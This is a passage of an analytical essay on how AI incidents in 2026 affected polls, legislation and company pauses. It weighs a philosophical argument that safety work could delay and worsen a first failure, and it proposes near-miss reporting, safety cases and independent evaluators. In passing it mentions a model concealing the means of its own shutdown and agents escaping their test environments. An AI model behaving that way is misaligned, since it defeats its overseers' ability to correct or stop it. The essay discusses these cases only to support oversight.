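The first and last of these polls, at 50% and 64% three weeks apart, aren't directly comparable, because one covered voters and the other all adults, and the questions may have differed. Besides the break-ins, people were hearing the heads of AI companies themselves call for a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. The timing alone therefore can't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind.

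Asking the same people the same question before and after an incident would give better evidence. If a survey is already under way when the news breaks, researchers can also compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. The shutdown bill is also weak evidence of an incident's effect, because its sponsors may have started work before they heard about the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and legislators seldom write a bill in eight days. The evidence on company pauses is stronger, because OpenAI tied its pauses to particular faults in its own systems.

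### Did people respond only to what they had seen?

Public concern was strongest about AI hacking, which had just been in the news. In an October poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. This gap doesn't prove that people neglect dangers they can't see, because hacking is plainly more likely than extinction and a well-informed person would rank the two the same way. Also, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, although most of those losses had not happened.

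The shutdown bill would mostly respond to harm after it occurred. According to АПН, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its systems if the company lost control of a model and at least ten people died or the damage exceeded $100 million. But the department could also act before anyone was hurt if a model tried to conceal the means of shutting it down.

The White House accord could also cover unseen risks, if the auditors look for them. Its supporters can't assume that the president has come to share their fears, since he had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the same report on the October poll. Anthropic's delay in November is a clearer example of responding to future risk, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But a summer of break-ins may have made the delay easier for Anthropic's leaders to explain to investors and staff.

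The polls also provide little evidence of what people would give up for safety, such as whether they would choose a safer system if it came a year later or cost more. About as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, and about half also considered promoting innovation highly important. People readily agree that several good things are important, as they do with disaster prevention.

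### Could preventing small failures lead to a bigger one?

If incidents make people more careful, then preventing them might leave the world less prepared. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn a similar idea into a philosophical argument against safety work. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

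Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that people shouldn't work on AI safety. They know the conclusion sounds implausible, and they ask anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false.

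One paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. By that standard, the break-ins of 2026 were not failures, and preventing them would not have counted as delaying one. The paper says other definitions would also work, though it calls the choice delicate.

A hypothetical example shows how preventing a small disaster could allow a larger one. A weak AI system could kill 10,000 people, and a stronger one built later could kill a million. Without safety work, the weak system fails, and the shock stops anyone from building the stronger one. If safety work prevents that failure, developers go on to build the stronger system.

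- If the stronger system is certain to fail, safety work leads to a million deaths instead of 10,000.
- If it has a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 either way.
- If its chance of failing is below 1%, safety work saves lives on average.
- If the first disaster changes nothing and developers build the stronger system anyway, safety work saves 10,000 lives whatever the later risk is.

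The argument therefore needs a later failure to be very likely, and it needs an early disaster to make people change course.

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to expect a later failure. Safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. It also requires great precision, which causing damage does not. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a single period in which the danger is greater could be enough to cause a failure.

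These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance stays below 2% over any number of years. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that the risk can't keep falling that fast because each improvement is harder than the last. That is a claim about engineering, which a comparison with darts can't prove or disprove.

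Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether an early failure would do any good. If a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be larger. They answer that AI is less predictable. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself better, and an AI industry that looks safe might attract more money and reach disaster sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

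The history of prevention partly supports the view that disasters build support for it. Kerr County got its sirens only after 119 people had died there. But people don't reliably learn the right lesson from disasters, and those who see a lucky escape may feel safer than before. The AI incidents of 2026 also led companies to stop training and to repair their systems, though the incidents didn't kill thousands of people. If developers can learn what they need to know from small failures, it makes more sense to report those failures than to stop preventing large ones.

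The argument is strongest against safety work that resembles the climber's chalk, because such work lets a company sell a more powerful system sooner without removing the main danger. Cappelen and colleagues allow that a measure like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall both less likely and less severe, could be a great idea. They also suggest that their reasoning might support a ban on some kinds of AI research. A ban would be like stopping the climb, which seems a more natural response to a doomed climber than withholding her chalk.

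### Making quiet success visible

AI companies could report near misses, as pilots do, to a neutral body that removes names before sharing the lessons. A near miss might be an agent that partly escaped its test environment, or a user who almost obtained instructions for a weapon. Such reports can prove that a type of fault exists and give other developers a chance to fix it. They would also help test the sceptics' case, which would be stronger if most of the reports were trivial.

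In AI as in aviation, voluntary reports can't show how common faults are. OpenAI's account of the Iranian operation has this limitation, because the company chose to publish it and nobody outside the company knows how many operations it missed. A report should also make clear how close the disaster came, so that readers don't find it reassuring.

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. An AI company that publishes one before a release commits itself to claims that later events can disprove. For example, the attack on Hugging Face would have disproved a claim that agents could not leave their test environment.

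But a safety case covers only the dangers its authors have thought of, and the company has an interest in a favourable conclusion. A quiet year afterwards is consistent with the safety case's claims, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were necessary. The company could gather evidence on whether they were by running the same simulated task with and without a safeguard. This would be the closest AI equivalent to Chrysler changing its clocks, though it would measure the safeguard's effect only in the simulation.

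Outside evaluators who work within a company can confirm repairs and pauses, and see near misses that the company would prefer not to publish. But like the public institutes, they depend on the company for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discusses a similar problem, in which auditors who receive a model before its release may seem at risk of losing early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access.

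The same arrangement would suit embedded evaluators, especially if the board also paid them and the company could block publication only of details that would help an attacker. They could then tell the public how many serious faults the company had found and fixed during a quiet year. They still could not measure deterrence or how much harm each fault would have caused.
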